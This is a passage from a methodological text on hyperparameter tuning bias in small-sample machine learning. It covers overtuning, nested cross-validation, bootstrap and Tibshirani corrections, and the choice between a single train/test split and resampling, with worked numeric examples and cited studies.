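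These biases average about 0.3 points, far less than the 12.2 and 8.3 points in Varma and Simon's null simulations. The benchmarks are larger than the simulated datasets, their features are informative, and neighbouring values of the two hyperparameters tend to give similar classifiers.

In the other protocol, which many published comparisons had used, the researcher tunes on the training cases of the first five of 100 random training/test splits, takes the median value of each hyperparameter, and uses those medians for all 100 splits. This lowered the apparent error in 11 of the 13 benchmarks, by up to 1.01 points, partly because some of the cases used for tuning reappear as test cases in other splits. But the error was still too low when Cawley and Talbot repeated the experiment on simulated data with entirely separate training and test sets. The median of five tuned values is more stable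 than any one of them, so the protocol hides the harm that noisy tuning would do to a researcher with only one training set.

The protocol also distorted comparisons between methods. When Cawley and Talbot tuned three classifiers separately on every split, they found no significant difference between them. Applying the median protocol to kernel ridge regression alone made it look significantly better than the other two. When all three used the protocol, kernel ridge regression still gained the most. The bias was greater for methods with noisier tuning, so the protocol favored them.

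### Overtuning and meta-overfitting

A tuned model can have a misleading score, and the tuning can also have made the model worse. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define a separate measure for each problem. As a search tries one configuration after another, the configuration with the lowest validation error so far is the incumbent. Suppose a search has had three incumbents:

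| Incumbent | Validation error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 32% |
| Second | 25% | 26% |
| Third | 22% | 28% |

Meta-overfitting is the current incumbent's true error minus its validation error (the winning score), here 28 − 22 = 6 points. Overtuning is the current incumbent's true error minus the lowest true error of any incumbent so far, here 28 − 26 = 2 points. The researcher would have had a better model by stopping at the second incumbent.

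Relative overtuning is this loss divided by the largest improvement the search had reached over the first configuration. In the example, it is 2/(32 − 26) = 0.33, so a third of that improvement was lost. A value above 1 means the final model is worse than the first one the researcher tried, which Schneider and colleagues call severe.

Overtuning cannot occur without meta-overfitting in at least one incumbent, because if validation errors equalled true errors, tuning would always select the best incumbent. Meta-overfitting, however, often occurs without overtuning. For example, if every validation error is 5 points too low, tuning still selects the best incumbent, but the error reported for it is 5 points too low.

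Overtuning also does not imply that tuning was a mistake. The third incumbent in the example is still four points better than the first.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the records of seven large tuning studies. They left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test result by less than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, because relative overtuning is an unstable measure when the gain is close to zero. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, about 70% (including those) had relative overtuning below 0.1, and about 10% had severe overtuning.

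These shares exclude runs that had little or nothing to gain from tuning, some of which may also have ended with a worse model than they started with. The shares also varied greatly between studies. In one study of neural networks there was almost no overtuning, but in two others it affected more than half of the runs and was severe in more than 15%.

### What raises the risk

To find out what drives overtuning, Schneider and colleagues analysed one of the seven studies in more detail. That study covered ten binary classification problems, with samples of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 cases and a separate test set of 5,000. Each of the 14,400 runs tried 500 random configurations. The four learners were the elastic net (a penalised linear model), a neural network, and XGBoost and CatBoost, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.

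The table converts the coefficients of their statistical models into multipliers. The baseline is an elastic net tuned for accuracy on 500 cases, with a fifth held out for validation. The odds are the probability of any overtuning divided by the probability of none. The third column shows the effect on relative overtuning in the runs where overtuning occurred.

| Change from the baseline | Odds of overtuning | Size when present | Change in meta-overfitting |
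|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases | × 0.76 | × 0.88 | −1.3 points |
| 5,000 cases | × 0.53 | × 0.66 | −2.6 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | × 0.75 | × 0.73 | −2.0 |
| Five-fold, repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 | −2.8 |
| AUROC as the measure | × 2.1 | × 0.80 | +2.1 |
| Log loss as the measure | × 1.2 | × 0.46 | different scale |
| Neural network | × 3.3 | × 3.4 | +1.7 |
| XGBoost | × 3.8 | × 8.8 | +1.2 |
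| CatBoost | × 5.0 | × 14.8 | +2.1 |

In the baseline setup, the validation score was about 3.0 points too optimistic. Five-fold cross-validation removed about two-thirds of that bias because it scores each configuration on all 500 cases instead of 100. More cases and repeated cross-validation reduced every problem in the table.

The choice of learner had the largest effect on overtuning. Flexible learners produce models that differ more from one configuration to the next, so a configuration is more likely to win by chance. Overtuning was more common with AUROC than with accuracy, but somewhat smaller when it occurred. It was less than half as large with log loss, which uses the predicted probabilities instead of counting right and wrong answers.

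Longer searches raised the odds of overtuning, but the effect levelled off. With search methods that use earlier results to pick the next configuration, overtuning was slightly more common than with random search but about a quarter smaller. A rule for stopping such searches early reduced overtuning only a little further.

The statistical models contain no interactions, so each multiplier averages over very different combinations. The smallest datasets had 500 cases, so the multipliers do not show how severe overtuning would be with 60, though the trend with sample size suggests it would be worse.

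### When the winning score is too low

Selection bias raises the winning score, while training-size bias lowers it. Varma and Simon describe the total bias as the sum of the two, so the winning score can be too high, too low or, by coincidence, about right.

This example uses the learning curve from the earlier section, error(n) = 0.20 + 3/n, for a hypothetical study of 60 cases, so the final model is 75% accurate. The researcher compares 20 configurations that all follow this curve and whose scores correlate at 0.9. The table gives the two biases and their sum, in percentage points of accuracy, calculated with the formula for the expected winning score.

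| Design | Training-size bias | Selection bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two folds | −5.0 | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| Five folds | −1.3 | +3.4 | +2.1 |
| Ten folds | −0.6 | +3.3 | +2.8 |

With two folds, each model trains on only 30 cases, and the winning score is too low despite the selection bias. With five or ten folds, it is too high. If the researcher compares only two configurations instead of 20, the selection bias with five folds falls to 1.0 point, and the winning score is slightly too low.

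Tsamardinos and colleagues conclude that nobody can know in advance whether the optimistic or pessimistic bias will be larger, because that depends on the unknown learning curve. A steep curve makes pessimism more likely. They expect optimism to dominate when there are many folds and many configurations, and they advise against reporting the winning score for small samples. A winning score that matches the test result is weak evidence that the evaluation was sound, because the two biases may have cancelled out.

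### When tuning barely matters

In larger datasets, selection bias can be small enough to ignore. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately chose the best of 30 random configurations using the same test cases on which they reported accuracy. They compared its accuracy with that of the configuration a separate validation set would have picked. They trained 36,000 neural networks across 40 combinations of model and dataset.

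The inflation depended on dataset size. It was 0.08 to 0.18 points with a pool of 60,000 images, and 1.3 to 2.8 points with 2,767 sentence pairs, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. In 35 of the 40 combinations, the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs.

The ranking of the models hardly changed when Fregonara and colleagues tuned all of them on the test set. The best model stayed the same on all five datasets, and only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places. But when they tuned one model at a time on the test set and its competitors on validation data, 18 of the 40 models overtook a competitor. A bias does little harm to a comparison if it is about the same for every model.

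The upward bias in the winning score can differ between methods, even when the researcher treats them all alike. In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) compared 12 algorithms on 115 datasets and ranked them by winning scores and by nested scores. Gradient boosting, which had the most hyperparameters to tune, ranked third on the nested scores and first on the winning scores.

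However, the difference had little practical effect when choosing an algorithm. Selecting by winning score and by nested score led to the same algorithm 62% of the time. When they disagreed, the two chosen algorithms usually performed almost equally well on new data. Wainer and Cawley limit this conclusion to algorithms with few hyperparameters, since theirs had at most three. The winning score is still not a fair estimate of the chosen algorithm's accuracy.

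Some searches run out of good configurations before they overfit. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) compared tuning methods and reported that validation and test results improved together, with only small gaps at the end. When the methods tuned a single algorithm, both results stopped improving at the same time, which suggests that the limited range of configurations was the constraint.

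Tuning can also have little effect on a model that learns its main hyperparameters during training, such as a Gaussian process. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning Under Small-Data Constraints* (2026), a study of abrasive waterjet milling, used 60 tuning trials with about 16 validation cases per fold. Tuning reduced the typical prediction error of gradient boosting and support vector regression by 0.08 to 0.09 mm, from a little over 0.5 mm, but had almost no effect on a Gaussian process. It raised the error from 0.43 to 0.50 mm for a two-stage model that fitted a physical formula and then fitted a Gaussian process to the residuals.

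A researcher with a small dataset can learn more about the value of tuning by comparing the tuned model with the same model at its default settings than by looking at the winning score. The comparison is fair only if both versions are scored on cases that were not used for tuning.

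## Separating tuning from scoring with nested cross-validation

A researcher with 60 patients has no spare cases for scoring a tuned model. Nested cross-validation works around this by tuning the model on part of the data in an inner loop and scoring it on the rest in an outer loop. The outer loop repeats with different patients held out until each patient has been scored once by a model tuned without their data. This takes several times as many model fits as ordinary tuning, and researchers disagree about when the extra work is worth doing.

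### The algorithm and its cost

Suppose that 20 of the 60 patients have the disease, and that the researcher wants to compare 50 configurations using five outer folds and five inner ones. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Shuffle the patients within each class and divide them into five outer folds of 12, each with four diseased and eight healthy patients.
2. Set one outer fold aside.
3. Divide the other 48 patients into five inner folds of nine or ten.
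4. Run ordinary five-fold cross-validation on these 48 patients for each of the 50 configurations. Every model trains on 38 or 39 patients.
5. Pick the configuration with the best inner score and train it on all 48 patients.
6. Score that model on the 12 patients set aside in step 2.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with each of the other outer folds.
8. Average the five scores from step 6. The average is the nested score.
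9. Build the final model by running steps 3 to 5 once more, this time on all 60 patients.

Imputation, scaling and feature selection have to run again inside each of these fits. The 50 configurations should also use the same inner folds within a round, so that none is chosen because its split was easier. Wainer and Cawley's example code makes new inner folds for each configuration, which adds noise to the choice unless a fixed random seed makes the splits identical.

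| Stage | Calculation | Model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Inner tuning in five rounds | 5 × 5 × 50 | 1,250 |
| Training each round's winner on 48 patients | 5 × 1 | 5 |
| Tuning on all 60 patients | 5 × 50 | 250 |
| Training the final model | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 1,506 |

Baygin and colleagues give the number of fits needed for the nested score alone as K₁(K₂C + 1), where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of outer and inner folds and C is the number of configurations. That is 1,255 fits here, in addition to the 251 that produce the final model and are needed even without nesting. At one second per fit, nesting increases the total time from four minutes to 25, which hardly matters for a penalised regression on 60 patients. For a neural network that trains for hours, the added time can make nesting impractical.

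Tsamardinos and colleagues count K²C + K + 1 fits, or 1,256, because their inner loop reuses the four remaining outer folds instead of making five new ones. Reusing the folds also keeps four diseased patients in every inner fold, whereas 16 diseased patients do not divide evenly into five. The models trained without folds 1 and 2 are the same whichever of the two is the outer fold, so the researcher can train them once. Doing this for every pair of folds cuts the inner fits from 1,000 to 500. The five models retrained with the winning configurations are already among the 250 fits that tune the final model, so they need no extra fits. The total falls to 751, provided that training the same configuration on the same patients always gives the same model.

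The interval method of Bates and colleagues goes by the same name but does no tuning.

### A score for the procedure

The nested score estimates how well the whole procedure works, including both the search over 50 configurations and the training of the winner. Tsamardinos and colleagues describe nested cross-validation as ordinary cross-validation of a learning method that tunes itself. Any other search method can therefore replace the grid, including one that uses earlier results to decide what to try next, as long as the whole search runs again in every outer round.

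The final model comes from step 9 and is not one of the five models from the outer rounds. Step 9 is the same tuning that a researcher would do without nesting. As Wainer and Cawley point out, nesting does not change the final model's hyperparameters. It changes only the accuracy that the researcher reports.

Step 9 also produces a winning score. If that score is 76% and the nested score is 70%, the researcher should report 70%. The six-point difference is a rough, noisy estimate of the selection bias. The nested score also has some training-size bias, because each outer round had only 48 patients for tuning and training.

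The outer rounds often pick different configurations. Five rounds might choose penalties of 0.1, 1, 0.1, 10 and 1, and step 9 might then choose 1. This is not a contradiction, because the nested score evaluates the tuning procedure rather than one particular penalty. Adopting the penalty from the round with the highest outer score is unreliable, since a score on 12 patients is mostly noise. Fixing the most common penalty and cross-validating it again on the same 60 patients brings back the selection bias, as in the first protocol that Cawley and Talbot examined.

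If different rounds select different penalties, the inner scores help show how much the disagreement matters. If penalties from 0.1 to 10 all score within a point of each other, the choice between them barely affects the model. If their scores differ widely and the best penalty still changes from round to round, the tuning is unstable, and the researcher may do better with fewer hyperparameters. The spread of the outer scores is a poor guide to unstable tuning, because scores on so few patients vary widely even when the five models are equally good.

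### Repeating the procedure with new splits

A nested cross-validation score depends on how the data happen to be split into folds. Steinert, Ruf and colleagues measured this dependence in *A refined approach for evaluating small datasets via binary classification* (PLOS ONE, 2024), using 515 students' answers to a test on electric and magnetic fields. They trained a support vector machine to predict whether a student got one question right, based on the student's other answers. They also used random subsets of 50 and 25 students to imitate smaller studies.

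Their pipeline selected features, standardised them and oversampled the smaller class within the innermost training sets. They tuned the number of features along with the other hyperparameters, which gave 180 configurations. With ten outer and five inner folds, one nested run takes 9,010 fits. They ran it five times with different random splits. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation between predicted and true classes that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

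| Students | Lowest of five runs | Highest of five runs | Standard deviation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 515 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With 25 students, one split would have suggested a useful classifier and another a useless one. Averaging five runs reduces this noise by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of five, but does not change the bias, because the repeated score is the mean of the single runs. Steinert and colleagues call repeated nested cross-validation almost free of bias, but they did not compare its scores with results on separate students, so their experiments support only the claim about noise.

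As with ordinary cross-validation, repeating nested cross-validation doesn't reduce the error that comes from which students happened to be sampled. With 50 students and about 70% accuracy, the binomial formula gives the coefficient a standard error of about 0.13, which is larger than the spread between splits.

Averaging repeated runs lowered the p-values in a test against chance. Steinert and colleagues shuffled the labels 50 times and counted how often the shuffled data scored as well as the real data. With 25 students, the p-value was 0.15 when they averaged five runs for every shuffle and 0.35 on average when they used single runs. With 50 students, the values were 0.04 and 0.05. This p-value is the probability of scoring at least this well if the labels had nothing to do with the features, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, as they describe it. The test takes a lot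 of computation. Five nested runs for each of 50 shuffles require about 2.3 million fits, and they recommend at least 999 shuffles for a good approximation.

The researcher should fix the number of repeats in advance and report the average score. Running several seeds and reporting the best one would reintroduce selection bias through the choice of split.

### Choosing an algorithm and reporting its accuracy

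Wainer and Cawley make the best-known argument against nesting. They ask whether someone who only wants to pick the best algorithm needs the nested score. Cawley had earlier written one of the main warnings about selection bias with Talbot, and he does not withdraw it in the later paper.

In one study, researchers split each of 115 datasets in half six times. On one half they picked an algorithm in two ways, once by the highest nested cross-validation score (five outer and five inner folds) and once by the highest score that any hyperparameter setting reached in ordinary five-fold cross-validation. They then trained both picks on that half and compared their accuracy on the other half.

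| Candidates | Both methods picked the same algorithm | Agreement if picked at random | Agreement on datasets with at least 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, support vector machine, gradient boosting | 71% | 33% | 80% |
| All 12 algorithms | 62% | 8% | 71% |

When nested and flat cross-validation picked different algorithms, Wainer and Cawley judged whether the loss of accuracy mattered by comparing it with the error of the nested score. This error is the distance between an algorithm's nested score and its accuracy on the other half of the data. For each split, they used the smaller of the two picks' errors as the threshold. With three candidate algorithms, the difference in accuracy between the picks was on average 0.4 percentage points below this threshold (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.7). They conclude that nesting is probably unnecessary for choosing among algorithms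 with few hyperparameters.

I find this convincing for datasets of a few thousand cases but less so for small ones, because the threshold for an irrelevant loss grows as the data shrink. In a dataset of 60 cases, the nested score comes from 30 cases and the accuracy from the other 30, so the two can easily differ by five to ten points, and a loss of that size would count as irrelevant. Agreement is also lower in smaller datasets. Subtracting the 32 larger datasets from the totals leaves about 68% agreement for three candidates and 59% for twelve in the remaining 83.

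Skipping the comparison and always using random forest, the algorithm with the best average rank, lost more accuracy. The loss exceeded the threshold by 1.1 points on average. Wainer and Cawley restrict their advice to people who need one good algorithm for one problem. It does not apply to scientists who want to show that one algorithm beats another, because the two kinds of score ranked the full set of 12 algorithms quite differently.

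The advice also does not extend to reporting the winning algorithm's accuracy, because the winning score is still too optimistic. Baygin and colleagues instead consider nesting useful when some choice in the procedure depends on the data, and of little benefit when a researcher specifies the model completely in advance and tests it once on a large untouched set.

Reporting the highest of several nested scores introduces an upward bias. For 12 equally good algorithms that are 70% accurate, scored on the same 50 cases with scores that correlate at 0.75, the formula from the previous section gives a bias of about 5 points. A researcher can avoid this bias by treating the algorithm as one more hyperparameter, so that the inner loop chooses it and the outer loop scores the choice.

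### Nested and non-nested scores on the same data

*A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS* (Pagés Navarrete, 2026) provides a direct comparison from astronomy. The study used a neural network with about 50,000 parameters to recognise planets from the periodic dips in a star's brightness. The network was trained first on 200,000 simulated brightness curves and then on 364 real ones, of which 111 showed planets and 253 were false positives. The only setting left to choose was when to stop the final training, within a limit of 40 passes through the data.

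In the nested version, Pagés Navarrete chose the stopping point on a fifth of each round's training curves and then scored the test fold once. In the other version, Pagés Navarrete chose the stopping point on the test fold itself. The average AUROC was 0.801 with nesting and 0.841 without it. The score without nesting was higher in all five folds, by 0.005 to 0.061.

An inflation of 0.04 from choosing only the stopping point is large enough to make an ordinary method look like an improvement, but I would be careful about attributing all of it to selection bias. The network in the nested version learned from only about 233 curves, because nobody retrained it after choosing the stopping point. If the other version learned from all 291 curves outside the test fold, part of the difference is training-size bias. If both learned from the same curves, the consistent sign of the difference across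 folds adds no evidence, because the best stopping point for a fold can never score below another stopping point on that fold. Choosing a separate stopping point for each fold also leaves more room for selection bias than ordinary tuning, which chooses one configuration that has to do well on average over all folds.

Nesting protects only against bias from choices made inside the loop. Pagés Navarrete had revised the simulated training data after scoring earlier versions of the network on real objects, including 109 of the 111 planets. Nesting cannot remove any influence those planets had on the design.

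A second study from 2026, *The Confidence Manifold*, appears to show that nesting makes no difference. Cho, Wu and colleagues projected a language model's internal activations onto a few dimensions, then trained probes, simple classifiers that read these activations, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In the nested version, an inner loop chose the number of dimensions from ten options. The comparison, which they call standard cross-validation, always used eight.

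| Language model | Nested AUROC | AUROC with eight dimensions | Best AUROC listed for one, five or eight dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.916 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.788 | 0.761 | 0.786 |

Cho and colleagues take the small difference for Qwen2-7B and the negative difference for GPT-2-Large as evidence that selecting hyperparameters did not inflate their scores. The comparison does not test this, because a setting fixed at eight dimensions was not selected from alternatives. The result for GPT-2-Large only shows that eight dimensions were too many for that model.

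The fairer comparison is between the nested score and the winning score. The last column, which comes from another of Cho and colleagues' experiments, gives an approximate selection bias of 0.011 for Qwen2-7B and zero for GPT-2-Large. A small bias is plausible here, since the data cover 817 questions and probes with five and eight dimensions behave similarly. The layer the probe reads from must also be chosen. Cho and colleagues write that the inner loop selected both the layer and the number of dimensions, but their detailed protocol lists only the numbers of dimensions it searched. The inner folds also ignored which answers belonged to the same question, although the outer folds kept them together. That cannot inflate the nested score directly, but it can lead the inner loop to choose a worse setting.

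### Correcting the winning score without new models

Ordinary tuning already produces each configuration's predictions for every left-out patient. Several corrections use these predictions to estimate the selection bias without further training.

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, treat each fold as a small study of its own. Let e_k(θ) be the error of configuration θ on fold k, θ* the overall winner, and θ_k the configuration that happens to be best on fold k alone. With K folds, their estimate of the bias is

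bias = (1/K) Σ [e_k(θ*) − e_k(θ_k)]

and the corrected error is the winning error plus this bias. Suppose three configurations make the following numbers of errors on the 60 patients:

| Configuration | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 19 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Best on that fold | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 14 |

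Configuration A makes the fewest errors, 17 out of 60, for an accuracy of 71.7%. Choosing the best configuration separately for each fold gives 14 errors in total, so the estimated bias is 3/60, or 5 points. The corrected accuracy is 66.7%, the same as predicting that everyone is healthy.

On gene-expression data from 128 tissue samples, half of them held out for testing, the winning error was 4.7%, the corrected error 7.4% and the test error 8%. Over 100 random halvings, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error 7.8%. The correction was less reliable in simulations with 40 cases and 1,000 features of pure noise, where the true error is 50%:

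| Classifier | Winning error, ten folds | Corrected, ten folds | Corrected, five folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 38.4% | 51.1% | not reported |
| Support vector machine | 47.5% | 49.8% | not reported |
| Gradient boosting | 43.2% | 55.2% | 51.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.0% | 57.7% | 52.4% |

With ten folds, each fold has only four cases, and some configuration will often get all four right by luck, which makes the estimated bias too large. Tsamardinos and colleagues give the extreme case of leave-one-out. If, for each case, at least one configuration is right, the best error on every fold is zero and the correction doubles the winning error, so an error of 70% becomes an impossible 140%. When the winning error is close to zero, the correction is also close to zero, however many configurations the researcher tried. Tsamardinos and colleagues advise against the method. In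 their simulations, the corrected score was still too optimistic on average with 20 or 40 cases and too pessimistic with 60 or more.

Their alternative, the bootstrap bias correction, works on the whole table of predictions, with one row per patient and one column per configuration. It repeats these steps several hundred times:

1. Draw 60 rows at random with replacement. About 38 different patients appear in the draw and about 22 do not.
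2. Find the column j with the lowest error on the drawn rows.
3. Record the error of column j on the rows that did not appear.

The corrected error is the average over all B repetitions:

corrected error = (1/B) Σ_b error of column j_b on the rows missing from draw b

The missing patients did not affect which column was selected, so the luck that helped it does not carry over to them. If one configuration is far better than the others, it is selected in every draw, and the corrected error approaches its ordinary cross-validation error. The printed algorithm omits the column in step 3, but *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) includes it.

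Tsamardinos and colleagues compared the methods on simulated prediction tables with 20 to 1,000 cases and 50 to 2,000 configurations. The best configuration's cross-validation score was too high by up to 17 points of accuracy, while nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap correction was more pessimistic than nested cross-validation by 1.3 points on average and by as much as 3.4 points with 20 cases. This is probably because each bootstrap draw contains only about 63% of the cases, so it picks a good configuration less reliably than the full data. The simulations generated predictions directly, without training models, so they cannot show training-size bias.

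They also ran 610 configurations on small samples from nine real datasets and measured the true AUROC on the 70% of each dataset they had held out. The winning configurations' cross-validation scores were too high with up to 100 cases. Nested and bootstrap-corrected scores had low bias, though it varied by dataset. With 40 cases, the nested score was still about 0.03 too high on two datasets.

When the measure is AUROC, the bootstrap pools predictions from different folds, which may not share a scale. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* describes a variant that avoids pooling by resampling whole folds instead of patients. This is crude with five folds, because a draw leaves out only 1.6 folds on average and about one draw in 26 leaves out none. The bootstrap is also less suited to searches that choose new configurations from earlier scores.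 Every patient has then influenced which configurations were tried, so the patients left out of a draw are not entirely unseen. Nested cross-validation handles this case properly because it repeats the whole search without the outer fold.

Tsamardinos and colleagues tried to save more time by dropping weak configurations after the first few folds. With up to 100 cases, this reduced the final model's performance by as much as 9%, because the procedure often dropped more than 95% of the configurations after a couple of folds, based on only a handful of predictions. They recommend waiting for at least 50 predictions before dropping any. A five-fold study of 60 patients has only 48 predictions per configuration after the fourth fold, so the rule would save no time.

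Repeating ordinary tuning on different splits was a better use of computing time than nesting. With ten folds, ten repeats need about as many fits as one nested run. Combined with the bootstrap correction, repeated tuning produced models at least as good as those tuned on a single split on most datasets with 40 or more cases, and the bias of the score stayed about the same. The extra fits in a nested run improve only the performance estimate, because the final model still comes from a single round of tuning. A researcher with 60 patients and a fast algorithm can do both by averaging over several splits when comparing configurations and running that whole procedure within each outer fold's training data.

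## Choosing between one held-out set and resampling

When the number of cases is fixed, holding out a test set leaves fewer cases for training, and a smaller test set gives a noisier result. Resampling methods, such as the bootstrap and cross-validation (including nested cross-validation), avoid this loss of cases but take more computing time because they require many more model fits.

### What each test case costs

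In the 60-patient example, the learning curve is error(n) = 0.20 + 3/n, so a model trained on all 60 is 75% accurate. A researcher holds out some of the patients, trains on the rest, records the test score, and then retrains on all 60 to get the final model. The recorded score can differ from 75% because the scored model trained on fewer patients and because the test set is small. The table gives both errors in percentage points and their total, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

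| Patients held out | Patients for training | Accuracy of the scored model | Training-size bias | Standard error of the test result | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48 | 73.8% | −1.3 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 20 | 40 | 72.5% | −2.5 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| 30 | 30 | 70.0% | −5.0 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| 40 | 20 | 65.0% | −10.0 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

The best single split here holds out about half the patients, and its score is still typically off by almost ten points. Five-fold cross-validation on the same 60 patients has a total error of 5.8 points if its predictions are independent. If its standard error is 1.6 times as large, as in the earlier example with 90 cases, the total is 9.2 points, which is slightly better than the best split. A researcher who holds out half the patients and does not retrain on all 60 also gets a worse model, 70% accurate instead of 75%.

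In *Optimally splitting cases for training and testing high dimensional classifiers*, Dobbin and Simon (2011) analysed how to divide cases between training and testing in gene-expression studies. They included a third source of error, the variation in true accuracy between models from different training sets, which was usually small. In simulations with 50, 100 and 200 cases, the best share for training was mostly between 40% and 80%. Using two-thirds of the cases for training was close to optimal when there were at least 100 cases and the signal was strong enough for 85% accuracy.

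The best split depends on the signal, which the researcher does not know in advance. When the genes barely separated the classes, the best choice was to train on 10 of 50 cases, because more training would not have helped. In a real dataset of 131 brain tumours, accuracy levelled off at about 83% after 40 training cases, so the best split used only 31% of the cases for training. Training on two-thirds instead raised the typical error of the estimate by 2.2 percentage points. In the four other real datasets, training on two-thirds raised the error by at most 0.4 points.

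Dobbin and Simon found that with 50 cases and a learnable signal, the best split was typically 40 for training and 10 for testing. Even if the model classifies all 10 test cases correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 69% to 100%. They conclude that 50 cases are probably too few to split and recommend resampling instead.

### The case against splitting

Many researchers split their data anyway. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a systematic review of medical models, found that 54 of 119 studies did so, using an average of 69% of the cases for development.

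Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, published in the BMJ, that researchers should generally avoid randomly splitting off one held-out set. Their main evidence is a simulation using data from 20,207 trauma patients in a clinical trial, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They repeatedly drew samples of 200 to 10,000 patients and fitted a logistic regression with four real predictors and ten noise variables. A model trained on all the patients had an AUROC of 0.815.

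A random split is unreliable with small samples, when a check on overfitting is most needed. With 200 patients, a 70:30 split gave test AUROCs that varied widely and averaged well below 0.815, because 140 patients were too few to train a good model and 60 were too few to test it. Testing on only 10% of the patients made the results vary even more. With very large samples, training and test scores were almost the same, so the split added no information.

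Collins and colleagues also warn that a researcher who dislikes the test result can keep re-splitting the data until the result improves. Splitting by date prevents this only if the researcher picks the cut-off date once. It also forces a choice between training on older patients, which produces a model of past care, and training on recent patients, which leaves only past patients for the test.

Some methodologists accept a single split when a model takes too much computation to fit repeatedly, or when privacy rules prevent researchers from combining two databases. In both cases they want very large training and test sets. For data from several hospitals or regions, they prefer to leave out one site at a time. Researchers did this with a model for hospital patients with covid-19, using data from 74,944 people in nine regions of the UK. The AUROC in the left-out region ranged from 0.75 to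 0.77, and the final model used everyone's data.

*Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* (Smith, Seaman and colleagues, 2014) supports resampling. It compares methods of estimating AUROC on records from pregnancy screening and hospital discharges. Repeated cross-validation and the bootstrap gave unbiased estimates, while estimates from single splits, leave-one-out and unrepeated cross-validation were biased, had larger errors, or both.

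Eertink, Heymans and colleagues (2022), in *External validation*, simulated 500 lymphoma patients and a model with a true AUROC of 0.731. Repeated five-fold cross-validation gave 0.71 ± 0.06, and a test set of 100 patients gave 0.70 ± 0.07. The ± 0.06 describes individual folds, which also had 100 patients each. The average over five folds varies less, so cross-validation is more precise than the similar spreads suggest. The model's predictors were fixed in advance, so the experiment does not cover tuning or feature selection.

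### Correcting the training score with the bootstrap

The bootstrap needs no left-out fold. The researcher trains the model on all the data, scores it on the same data, and then estimates how much that score exceeds the performance on new cases. Collins and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Train the model on all 60 patients and score it on them. Suppose the AUROC is 0.85.
2. Draw 60 patients at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
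3. Repeat every modelling step on this bootstrap sample, including any feature selection and tuning.
4. Score the new model on the bootstrap sample and on the original 60 patients. The difference is the optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 500 times and average the optimism.
6. Subtract the average from the score in step 1.

If the bootstrap models average an AUROC of 0.88 on their own samples and 0.80 on the original patients, the optimism is 0.08. Subtracting it from the original model's apparent AUROC of 0.85 gives a corrected AUROC of 0.77. The method assumes that a bootstrap sample relates to the 60 patients roughly as the 60 patients relate to the population, so the drop in score from sample to patients approximates the drop from patients to population.

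In this method, the researcher refits the whole model on each resample, and the correction covers both selection bias and ordinary overfitting. The bootstrap correction of Tsamardinos and colleagues instead resamples finished predictions and removes only selection bias.

Unlike cross-validation, the bootstrap optimism correction overestimates accuracy for models that memorise their training cases, because each bootstrap sample includes 63% of the original patients on average. For example, a nearest-neighbour model trained on random labels has a true accuracy of 50% but scores 100% on its own bootstrap sample. On the original patients, it scores 100% for the 63% in that sample and 50% for the rest, or about 82% overall. The estimated optimism is therefore 18 points, which gives a corrected accuracy of 82% instead of 50%.

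When a researcher tunes by cross-validation inside a bootstrap sample, repeated patients cause the same leak as oversampling before the split, so all copies of a patient should stay in the same fold.

For a regression with few predictors, the bootstrap can also estimate the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. Multiplying the regression coefficients by the bootstrap-corrected slope shrinks the predictions towards the average.

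The bootstrap does not always perform best. In the lymphoma simulation of Eertink and colleagues, it gave an AUROC of 0.67 ± 0.02. Its spread was the narrowest of the three methods, but its estimate was the furthest from the true value of 0.731, which fell outside its 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.71.

### Tuning on one split or on five folds

Researchers also have to choose between a single split and resampling when they tune. Those who train neural networks usually score all configurations on one validation set, because each fit is expensive. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, measured what this costs in small samples by comparing three protocols:

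- **Fixed split.** One random fifth of the development images scores every configuration.
- **Reshuffled split.** Each configuration gets a new random split of the same proportions.
- **Cross-validation.** The same five folds score every configuration, and the researcher averages the five scores.

Under each protocol, the search tried 50 configurations for the medical images, and the winning configuration was then retrained on all the development images. The outcome was the absolute difference between that configuration's AUROC in the search and the retrained model's AUROC on a large test set shared by all three protocols.

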